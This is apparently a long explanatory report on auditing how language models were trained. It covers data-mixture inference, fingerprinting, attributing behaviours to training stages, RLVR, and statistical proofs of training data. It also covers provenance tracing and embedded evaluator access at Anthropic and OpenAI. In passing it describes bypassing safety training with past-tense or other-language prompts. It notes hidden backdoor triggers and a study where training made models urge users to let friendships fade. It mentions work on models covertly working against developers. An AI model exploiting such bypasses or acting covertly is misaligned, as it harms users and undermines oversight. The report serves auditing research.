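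Suppose the remaining movement is from (0, 0) to (3, 4), in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A sample that would push the weights by (1, 2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, while one that would push them by (2, −1) scores 0.4. If news articles tend to score like the first sample and reviews like the second, the developer probably used more news than reviews. WARP averages the scores for each category and converts the averages into proportions, either with a fixed formula or with a small network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

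Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a small GPT-2 on 40 known mixtures from each of four text collections. The mixtures combined between three and ten categories, such as news topics or review ratings. These are the average errors in the estimated proportions, using the best of three ways to create the artificial checkpoints:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
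| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| The same, with real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

Membership inference tries to detect which individual examples were in the training data. Here it uses how much the model's loss on each example fell during fine-tuning. An error of 0.046 means the category estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

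WARP didn't consistently beat membership inference, which did better on two of the four collections for each model. On a collection of Yahoo questions with ten categories, WARP's best error for GPT-2 was 0.063, hardly better than the 0.069 from guessing equal proportions.

In the last row of the table, real checkpoints from the fine-tuning run led to worse estimates than artificial ones made from the base model and the endpoint. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training paths are noisier, which makes the pattern harder for the network to learn. For this question, an auditor who had the base model and the endpoint wouldn't have gained anything from the checkpoints in between.

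The trained network needs other models with known histories, though. Each test used 32 of them, all fine-tuned from the same base model on the same collection as the audited model. Nobody has shown that the method works on a large model trained in several stages, or when the data include a category the auditor didn't think of.

### Identifying a model's ancestor

Developers who release their weights may want to know whether someone else's model is a modified copy. They can check using methods called fingerprints, which look for inherited features. The simplest compare the two models' weights directly. This works well after light fine-tuning but can fail if the copy was trained much further or had parts of its network removed.

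Other fingerprints compare activations, often with CKA. REEF, a popular method, runs 200 inputs through both models and treats a CKA below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that this test can be badly misleading. With 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, two sets of random numbers have a CKA of 0.976. A corrected version of CKA reduces this to 0.001.

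The correction doesn't solve the whole problem, because separately trained language models have similar representations. Tang and colleagues compared seven models, including three of Alibaba's Qwen models. None of the seven descended from another. Their corrected CKA scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, so every pair would count as related under REEF's threshold. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 had the highest score, but Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, which come from different developers, reached 0.77. The average fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when they replaced the trained weights with random ones, so the shared architecture explains only part of the similarity.

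They then added the assistant version of each model and applied REEF's procedure with the corrected measure. Similarity averaged 0.801 for related pairs and 0.646 for unrelated pairs, but the two groups' scores overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own assistant version (0.674), so no threshold could classify both pairs correctly.

Tang and colleagues' alternative, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the activations, how that change compares with the next layer's, and how far the activations have moved from where they started. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect these measurements. They report that TrFP distinguishes related from unrelated models and still works after fine-tuning, pruning, merging and deliberate attempts to defeat it.

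Models can also produce similar outputs without sharing an ancestor. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. The training-order test avoids this problem because similar data doesn't produce a correlation with one particular random order. However, the test requires the training record, while a fingerprint requires only the two models.

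None of these ancestry tests would reliably detect ordinary distillation, because the student model may have started from unrelated weights. A model can write like DeepSeek-R1 without being a modified copy of it. An auditor who tests only for copied weights could therefore wrongly clear a developer of distillation, and vice versa.

### From separate answers to a whole history

The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of endpoint. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and Qwen 3 32B score within half a point of each other on three benchmarks, but these scores do not show whose answers Olmo learned from. A test of writing style can detect DeepSeek-R1's influence on the Olmo 3 family, and the likelihood test for reversed fine-tuning can detect a stage of training that no longer affects the safety score.

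But each test needs a specific question and something to compare the model with, such as a recorded order, a list of teachers, labelled data or a possible ancestor. Suppose every test worked perfectly on one model, and an auditor learned which base model it came from, that it had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and that 40% of the data in its last round of fine-tuning was mathematics. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the model had an earlier teacher that left no detectable trace, whether DPO came before or after reinforcement learning, or which of these steps made the model refuse a particular request.

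## How can a property be traced to a stage or a set of training data?

Suppose a model refuses 80% of a set of borderline requests, and its developer says that a late safety stage is the reason. This causal claim compares the model with the one the developer would otherwise have ended up with. If the model would have refused 30% without the safety stage, the stage added 50 percentage points. If the developer would instead have trained it for equally long on ordinary conversations, and it would then have refused 55%, the stage added 25 points. Both figures can be correct, so anyone who says where a property came from also has to say which alternative they are comparing the model with.

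Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, compare the real run with one that skips a single stage and carries out all the others. If Y(1) is a measurement of the real model, such as its refusal rate, and Y(0) is the same measurement of the model that skipped the stage, the stage's effect is

τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

The developer can measure Y(1) directly but has to retrain the model to measure Y(0). A checkpoint saved just before the stage isn't a substitute, because it hasn't been through the later stages.

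An early checkpoint doesn't show what a shorter run would have produced either. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model pretrained on 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken after 40 billion tokens of a longer run. After the same SFT, the model from the shorter run solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark within 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9.4%. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the checkpoint was taken before that stage.

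### One run or the average of many

The alternative also matters when someone asks which training data caused a behaviour. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, by Biderman and colleagues, distinguishes between asking what the data did in the actual run, in their actual order, and asking what they would do on average if the developer reshuffled all the data and trained again.

The answers can differ because data seen late in training tend to have more influence. Suppose a document makes a certain answer 9 percentage points more likely if it appears in the last tenth of training, but only 1 point more likely otherwise. If it appeared in the last tenth of the real run, its effect in that run was 9 points, but its average effect over all possible orders is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 points. An auditor explaining this model's answer needs the effect in the real run, while a developer deciding whether to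 use the document again needs the average. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse the two.

They begin their wider case for studying the training process by criticising developers who patch unwanted behaviour without finding out why it developed. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place.

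Looking only at finished models can also lead to mistaken explanations. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class of object, and researchers hoped they would help explain how the networks work. Later studies found that these neurons damage performance and are left over from early training.

Biderman and colleagues want a science that lets developers predict a property before a training run ends, intervene while it is developing, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Developers can already predict a model's loss from its size and training compute, but they can't do this for most other properties. For example, a developer might want the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match their share in the real workforce. Matching that share in the training images isn't enough, and no known training method achieves this.

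The best objection is that developers have to reduce harm now and can't wait for such a science. A patch can work even if nobody knows why it was necessary. Biderman and colleagues accept that patches are often needed, but reply that they break easily. Users can sometimes get around safety training by asking a harmful question in the past tense or in a less common language. This shows that current patches are inadequate, but not that a theory of training would provide better ones soon. The objection matters less for auditing, because auditors can't tell from a patch, even a perfect one, where the behaviour came from.

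### Following an effect through training

Retraining a large model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so researchers try to estimate the result from gradients. They calculate how a small change at one training step would affect the final model.

In the one-weight model used earlier, the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each update changes the weight to 0.9w + 0.1x, so any earlier difference in the weight shrinks to 0.9 times its size. If leaving out an example changes the weight by 0.1 at first, the change shrinks to about 0.035 after 10 more updates and 0.0005 after 50. Multiplying the remaining change by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated effect on that loss.

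A real network needs a huge matrix in place of the number 0.9. Software can avoid writing out the matrix by working backwards through training. It calculates how the test loss depends on the final weights, then on the weights one update earlier, and so on to the start. At each update, it combines this sensitivity with each example's contribution to the update, so one backward pass can score every example in the run.

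These scores are exact only for very small changes, and removing data is not always a small change. The multiplier can also be greater than 1, which makes differences grow as training continues. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of their estimate. This limit can grow exponentially with the number of training steps left, so early stages are the hardest to assess.

Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining networks with one of three stages left out. For photographs of faces, the correlation between estimated and actual effects rose from 0.55 for the first stage to 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third, as the theory suggests. But for chest X-rays it was 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74, so the last stage's effect isn't always the easiest to estimate. The method also requires a detailed record of the run, including the optimiser's states, and nobody has shown that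 it works on the largest models.

### How far back do the estimates work?

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested a backward method called MAGIC on language models learning arithmetic. The models, with 86 million or 152 million weights, were trained from scratch. Half of their data was web text, and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and computer code. They were trained on multiplying and then adding, but tested on adding and then multiplying. The larger model eventually solved all 200 test problems, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

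MAGIC scored each block of 512 tokens for its effect on the test loss. To check the scores, Lee and colleagues removed random sets of blocks, retrained the model, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

For a full run of the smaller model, 44.7% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. The sensitivity grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which over 30,518 steps would multiply it by more than 10⁵², while the largest number in the common 32-bit format is about 3 × 10³⁸. Limiting the growth fixed the problem, but the correlations with retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which could easily be due to chance.

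The method worked much better over short periods. Lee and colleagues resumed training the larger model from four checkpoints, which solved between 0 and 174 of the test problems, and scored only the data from the next 100 steps. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.99. However, these data were new, so the scores show what the model learned from them, not where the ability it already had came from.

The rankings of individual blocks also applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings had correlations of −0.01 to 0.09. An auditor therefore can't check a claim about one passage's influence by training a similar model and scoring the passage there.

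Broader patterns did carry over between runs. Worked examples and isolated facts appeared 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as expected among the most helpful 5% of blocks, and also among the most harmful 5%. The model was thus especially sensitive to these formats, but this doesn't show whether they helped overall. To find out, Lee and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint that had just begun to solve the problems, leaving out one format at a time:

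| Data left out | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The model needed the worked examples to pass this test. It may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers, because the test used the same format as the examples.

Even accurate scores can miss an important cause if they cover only part of training. Lee and colleagues gave two of the smaller models the same 800 steps of mathematics, one after pretraining on code and the other after pretraining on web text. The model pretrained on code then solved 130 test problems, while the other solved 26. Scores from windows in the mathematics phase agreed almost perfectly with retraining for both models, but they can't explain this difference because it came from the earlier phase.

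### A behaviour that needs two stages

Adding up the effects of separate stages can be misleading if the stages interact. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Behavioral Couplings*. They wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, an invented character who explains science in the playful style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They trained language models on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned the models on answers that explained science in Ducky's style but never mentioned friendship.

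After both stages, the models began telling users to let their friendships fade, which they did in none of the tested responses after either stage alone. Hahm and colleagues found the same pattern with two other characters and in two models, one with 9 billion weights and one with 20 billion. The behaviour that the fine-tuning didn't target appeared in 23 to 93% of responses after both stages.

Suppose the behaviour appears in 90% of responses. The rate would have been 0% without the documents and also 0% without the fine-tuning, so each has an effect of 90 points. The two effects add up to 180 points, twice the actual rate. The experiment gives no reason to prefer an equal split of the credit between the two stages over any other split.

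This is why the question of which stage caused the behaviour has no single answer, though narrower questions do. The model discouraged friendships, rather than doing something else, because of what the documents described, and it started when it did because of the fine-tuning.

An auditor who tested the model between the stages would find nothing wrong. If they tested it again at the end, they would see that the unwanted behaviour had appeared during harmless training on science answers, and might blame that stage alone. Hahm and colleagues found one way to detect the problem earlier, which was to instruct the model to adopt the behaviour that the later fine-tuning would target, such as Ducky's way of explaining science. The unwanted behaviour then appeared in 45 to 56% of responses. But an auditor would have to guess which harmless instruction to try. Fine-tuning on similar behaviours that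 weren't in the documents produced the unwanted behaviour in at most 10% of responses.

Searching the training data might not reveal the cause either. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After they fine-tuned the model only on the rubber-duck style, it recommended whisky in 64% of responses, although no document mentioned both that style and whisky. For the other two characters, the equivalent figures were 71% and 100%.

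Once Hahm and colleagues knew which behaviour to expect, they could train the model against it before fine-tuning, and the behaviour never appeared in their tests. This supports the practical objection to Biderman and colleagues, since the patch required knowing what to look for but not a theory of training. The documents were also artificial and concentrated on a few characters. We don't know how often ordinary pretraining data create such links.

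### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning ability?

RLVR can greatly improve a model's results on mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model new ways of reasoning or mostly makes it more reliable at using methods it learned in pretraining.

The main evidence for the second view comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of solving it within 16 attempts, but will almost certainly solve it within 1,024. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Yue and colleagues that pretrained models often catch up with their RLVR versions when both get enough attempts.

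Qi and colleagues provide controlled evidence for this view. They trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion weights from scratch, varying the amount of each kind of training. Without extra pretraining on mathematics, adding RLVR to SFT sometimes made a model worse. RLVR tended to help more as the amount of this pretraining increased. When they continued RLVR beyond four passes through its data, the proportion of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell, but a growing share of its attempts at those solved problems were correct.

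Qi and colleagues conclude that prolonged RLVR mainly makes models more confident in answers they could already produce. But in one of their comparisons of 1-billion-weight models, RLVR also raised the proportion of problems solved within 16 attempts from 34.5% to 45.1%. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the model could occasionally solve the additional problems before RLVR.

Newer studies also find that much of the ability is already in the original model. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a standard RLVR method lost 6.3% of the problems the original model could solve and gained only 5.4%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that replacing a few of the original model's token choices let it solve more problems within 256 attempts than the RLVR model could. But RLVR did more than make the original model favour its most probable answers, since that change alone didn't consistently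 reproduce the gain on AIME.

The effect of a training stage also depends on its length. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short RLVR mostly taught a model to format its answers. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy under a lenient marking rule rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning.

### Building new methods from old parts

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the strongest evidence that RLVR can create something new in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language with known rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". During RLVR, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take too many tokens, so the model needed valid shortcuts that combined several rules.

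The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on easier ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew the rules, so they could check every step. The model first got better at applying single rules, then developed valid shortcuts and reused them. Training on the model's own successful answers without reinforcement learning improved results faster at first, but the gains soon levelled off and the model produced many more invalid shortcuts.

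The shortcuts still depended on pretraining, and appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained long chains of reductions. When the data contained just as many reductions but fewer in a row, the model developed far fewer shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore describe RLVR as building new procedures from parts that pretraining supplied.

They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. It learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before RLVR, even in 1,024 attempts. It also correctly used a shortcut on seven of the nine circuits where the shortcut applied, although training had never required it.

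Results from chess support both sides. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games and later used RLVR on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised correct moves with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it sometimes strengthened wrong moves. A move with a probability of 4% has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so in some of these cases RLVR may only have made a rare choice common.

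*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why studies reach different conclusions. The researchers find that RLVR usually keeps a model close to its pretrained state, so the model improves most on problems it already handles well. Training on hard problems can extend what the model can do, but may also make it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can hide real gains on familiar mathematics, but the gains are easier to see on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has less to forget.

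Qu argues that the question can't be answered without knowing what the model could do before RLVR. To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The models then received identical RLVR on problems that required both operations. These are the average success rates for a single attempt by Qwen3-1.7B:

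| Training before RLVR | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations separately | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

In the third row, RLVR added 38.8 percentage points. But without the 100 combined examples, the model would have scored 0% even after RLVR, so the examples added 45.2 points. As with Ducky, the separate effects add up to more than the total. Someone will credit RLVR if they compare the models before and after it, but will credit the earlier training if they compare the second and third rows.

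Another model, Gemma-3-1B, also learned both operations separately and failed all 64 attempts at every test problem before RLVR. Yet RLVR raised its success rate to 47.6%. Qu later found that, before RLVR, Gemma solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RLVR a few successes to reward. The test problems alone had shown no difference between Gemma and Qwen.

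## What evidence would verify a developer's account of training?

To trace a behaviour to a stage of training, you have to know which stages there were, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's account for that. How an auditor could check the account depends on the specific claim, and the table covers four possible claims and four kinds of evidence. The most complete kind of evidence is a training transcript, a record of data, code, settings and checkpoints that lets someone else repeat parts of the run.

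| Claim | Endpoint panel | Final model with its weights | Saved checkpoints | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We used no copyrighted books" | Could refute it if the model recites a book | Tests may detect a particular book but can't rule out all books | May show when the model learned a text | Could largely confirm it, except for small hidden additions |
| "We removed this data" | Shows at most that the model no longer repeats it | Can't confirm it, because different data can lead to the same weights | Could refute it if the weights never changed | Could confirm that the developer retrained without it |
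| "We didn't distil the model" | Only shifts the odds | Tests of writing style may identify a teacher from a list | May show a sudden move towards a teacher's style | Shows which texts the model learned from, but not always who wrote them |
| "Its safety comes from pretraining" | Shows only how it behaves now | May contain traces of later safety training | Show when refusals appeared, but not why | Lets the auditor retrain without a later stage, at great cost |

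The claim about books is much easier to refute than to confirm. A model that recites a whole chapter has almost certainly trained on it, but a model that recites nothing may have trained on thousands of books without memorising them. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a list of all the training texts and some reason to believe the list is complete.

### Making a transcript hard to fake

A developer could invent a transcript. The crudest fake would claim that training started from the finished weights, so there would be no training to explain. Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme, addresses the related problem of disputes over who owns a model. The person who claims to have trained the model provides a transcript, and a verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. The scheme only needs to catch forgers who use less computing power than the original run.

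A developer who lies about training data has already paid for the training run and has all the real checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter standard, Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer must be unable to find a second dataset that would have produced the same weights in an honest training run, and the auditor must be able to detect checkpoints that didn't come from the training described.

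The method starts before training, when the developer computes the random seed from the training data. They run every training example through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. They join these codes together, add a 32-bit number they choose, and hash the result to get the seed. Public random-number generators then use the seed to produce the initial weights and the order of the data.

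If the developer later deletes one book from the declared dataset, the seed changes and every other text gets a new position, so the real checkpoints no longer fit the declared order. The developer can look for a more convenient seed only by trial and error. The 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion seeds for each dataset, far fewer than the number of possible orders. This defence prevents a developer from swapping batches in the log after training, as in the forgeries by Thudi and colleagues.

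After training, the developer hands over the transcript. The auditor recalculates the seed, checks the initial weights and the order of the data, and repeats the training for selected segments between checkpoints. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the auditor compares the error with how far the weights moved:

relative error = distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints / average distance that the two versions moved.

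If both versions moved 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the relative error is 5%. Repeating the same segment several times shows how much error to expect when the record is accurate.

Re-running segments takes a lot of compute. Choi and colleagues' main experiment divided a training run into 18 segments, so repeating one took about 5.6% of the compute used for the original training. If a developer had faked nine segments, an auditor who repeated three at random would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one. With only one fake segment, the chance would be 17%. The auditor therefore needs a test that covers every segment with less compute.

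### Checking what the model has just memorised

The cheaper test uses the fact that models temporarily overfit to recent data. For a text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d.

If a checkpoint came from training on a segment's data, memorisation of that data should jump at that checkpoint. When Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, memorisation of each segment peaked at the next checkpoint and then gradually faded. Kuditipudi and colleagues' later test for a known training order depends on the same kind of fading.

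The pattern also appeared in Pythia models and was clearer with 1 billion weights than with 70 million. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

The auditor can also estimate how much of the declared data a developer might have skipped. They measure how much the model's memorisation of each held-out text changed over a segment, then find the value that the lowest 10% fall below. If the model trained on the segment's texts, far fewer than 10% of those texts should fall below that value. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about 10% of the segment (0.01/0.10 = 0.1). If the developer had skipped half of it, about 5.5% of the texts would fall below the value, and the limit would rise to 55%.

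This gives only an upper limit, so a high value justifies repeating the segment but doesn't prove cheating. In 20 GPT-2 runs with different seeds, the test used a 1% sample of the texts and consistently distinguished honest segments from ones where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

Choi and colleagues tried four ways to cheat:

| What the developer does | How the auditor can detect it |
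|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints haven't memorised the earlier data |
| Fills the gap with averages of real checkpoints | The artificial checkpoints haven't memorised the declared data |
| Trains on extra, undeclared data | The weights move unusually far, and repeating the segment gives a different result |
| Skips some of the declared data | Too many texts show little memorisation |

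Testing memorisation doesn't help detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't have the texts. A developer could also skip some declared data to make room for the extra data, which would hide the unusually large movement of the weights that the extra data would otherwise cause. The test for skipped data might then be the only one to reveal a problem.

Checking the seed and memorisation takes about 1.3% of the original training compute if the auditor samples 1% of each segment, plus the compute for any repeated segments. Retraining the whole model would take much more. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that retrained every model to check it would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

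### What the method misses

The most important gap in Choi and colleagues' method is that it may miss small additions to the training data. One segment of the GPT-2 run had about 490 million tokens, and the smallest addition tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, which is roughly 190 books of 130,000 tokens each. The method would probably not detect a single book added to one segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet detect copyright violations. It could also miss hidden triggers for bad behaviour, which a developer can insert with a few examples or a slight edit to the weights.

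The seed prevents a developer from falsifying the training record after the run, but not from declaring one dataset at the start and training on a slightly different one. It also can't help with existing models unless their developers derived the seeds from the data. An auditor could still test those models' checkpoints for memorisation.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to verify because the model writes its own training answers, so nobody can hash them before training starts. The same should apply to on-policy distillation. A developer could prove which data they used for pretraining and SFT but still be unable to prove what happened during RLVR. Stages with fixed data are easier to verify because the developer can calculate a new seed for each one.

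The tests are statistical, and Choi and colleagues don't claim they are provably secure. A developer might combine several kinds of cheating, or train on undeclared data with a lower learning rate than they report, so that the weights change less.

### Hardware, secrecy and cryptographic proofs

An auditor needs hardware that can repeat segments of the training run, though not bit for bit. This may be impossible if the developer used rare or proprietary machines. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to repeat a chosen segment on their own machines and save checkpoints more often. The auditor could then choose a shorter segment within it and ask again, until the segment was short enough to check independently. They did not test this procedure.

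Developers may also refuse to hand over their data, code and weights. These could instead be kept on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The auditor would hold only the hashes and use them to confirm that the files on the cluster were the ones the developer had declared.

In principle, cryptography could let an auditor verify a developer's account without trusting the developer or repeating the training. The developer would publish a mathematical proof that a particular program, given data with particular hashes, had produced the finished weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor could verify this without seeing the data. Choi and colleagues judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs of whole training runs were too slow to be practical, so they turned to statistical tests. Later schemes such as zkUnlearner apply cryptographic proofs to the removal of data.

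A complete proof of this kind would detect even one undeclared book, because the declared calculation wouldn't produce the published weights. But it wouldn't show where the declared data came from, since a file's hash doesn't show whether a competitor's model wrote the contents. To verify a claim that a model wasn't distilled, an auditor also has to investigate how the developer obtained the data.

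### Records of where the data came from

The history of a dataset can be hard to reconstruct, even when developers publish a lot. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, an AI system that searches papers, code and documentation for the models and datasets that contributed to a given model. It then searches the documentation of those models and datasets, and so on. The researchers first tried to do this by hand, but the results for a single model were still incomplete after many hours of expert work.

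ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies across four well-documented releases, including Olmo 3. The best general-purpose AI system tested found 314. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, verified the dependencies by checking the cited sources. ModSleuth runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, so the two may share some mistakes.

A developer's summary can omit a teacher model. For example, the main paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant model, says that OpenAI models generated the training data. An appendix mentions further data from ScholarQA, a system whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. In several cases, developers did not know about the dependencies that ModSleuth found, so a developer can honestly deny having used a competitor's model and still be wrong.

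Whether a model counts as distilled can also depend on the definition. Llama 3 rated web pages for educational value, and its ratings were used to train a classifier that selected some of the mathematics pages for pretraining the small model SmolLM3. Llama 3 could influence what SmolLM3 learned from those pages without writing any of them. Llama 3's licence restricted the use of its outputs to improve other language models, but Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether that restriction covers this use.

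In the wider graph for the four releases, 350 verified relationships involved work on training data, such as writing or filtering it, and only 28 involved passing one model's weights to another. Tests for copied weights would miss almost all of the influence through data.

Training records can also explain puzzling scores. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matched Qwen 3 32B on three benchmarks but scored far higher on IFBench. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used constraints from IFBench's training set. This may account for part of the gap, but measuring how much would require a comparison training run without those constraints.

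ModSleuth finds only what developers disclose, so a secretive developer's model can appear to have fewer dependencies than an open developer's model. Public records of closed models often contain little detail. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a score of 0 for disclosing what usage data it used in training.

### Keeping records while training happens

Recording decisions as people make them is easier than reconstructing them afterwards. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological record that reveals later tampering. For pretraining, it would include the source and licence of each dataset, how the developer filtered it, the version used in training, and the settings and checkpoints of the run. For fine-tuning, it would also include human feedback, reward models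 and the runs that used them.

An audit trail differs from a model card, the summary developers often publish with a model, because it also records who approved each decision and any exceptions they made. For instance, it should show who allowed the use of any disputed dataset and why. Ojewale and colleagues also provide a software library for recording these events during ordinary development.

Tamper protection preserves only what someone entered in the audit trail, so a dataset that the developer left out on the day of training will stay missing. An auditor could reduce this risk by comparing the trail with checkpoints and repeated segments of training. If these technical tests detected an undeclared dataset, a record of approvals would help explain it.

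The EU's AI Act requires much less than a full transcript. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary can name the main sources without showing whether they included a particular book. Article 12, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, concerns automatic logs for high-risk systems. These logs would help regulators check how a system operated, but wouldn't show how its developer trained it.

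California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, calls for public summaries of training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent evaluators. None of these measures gives the public enough information to repeat any part of a training run.

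### Letting evaluators inside

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators could watch models develop during training, but that there were no standards for what information they should see.

The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work under these terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This may include access to training data and checkpoints, but the description doesn't confirm it.

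Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. The restriction on architecture matters most for verifying a transcript, because nobody can repeat a training segment without knowing the architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share architectural details if there is a strong enough reason and the request is approved internally.

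OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. The company explicitly includes checkpoints, source code and training data among the resources they may receive, according to the passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each assessor gets only what its own task requires. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms:

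| Assessor | Task | Evidence about training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and samples of the model's activity from that run |
| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Test results and supporting data on model behaviour |
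| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs | Analysis of the models' internal activity |

These arrangements could verify some claims about training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control. Checkpoints and intervention records are useful evidence on this question. But selected data can't show that a developer used no copyrighted books, because the books might be in data the assessors didn't receive.

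Critics doubt that the assessors will have enough access even to do their own tasks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

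Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the access also seems limited by METR's own standard, which is that independent experiments should ideally involve access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the training code.

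### Trusting the evaluator

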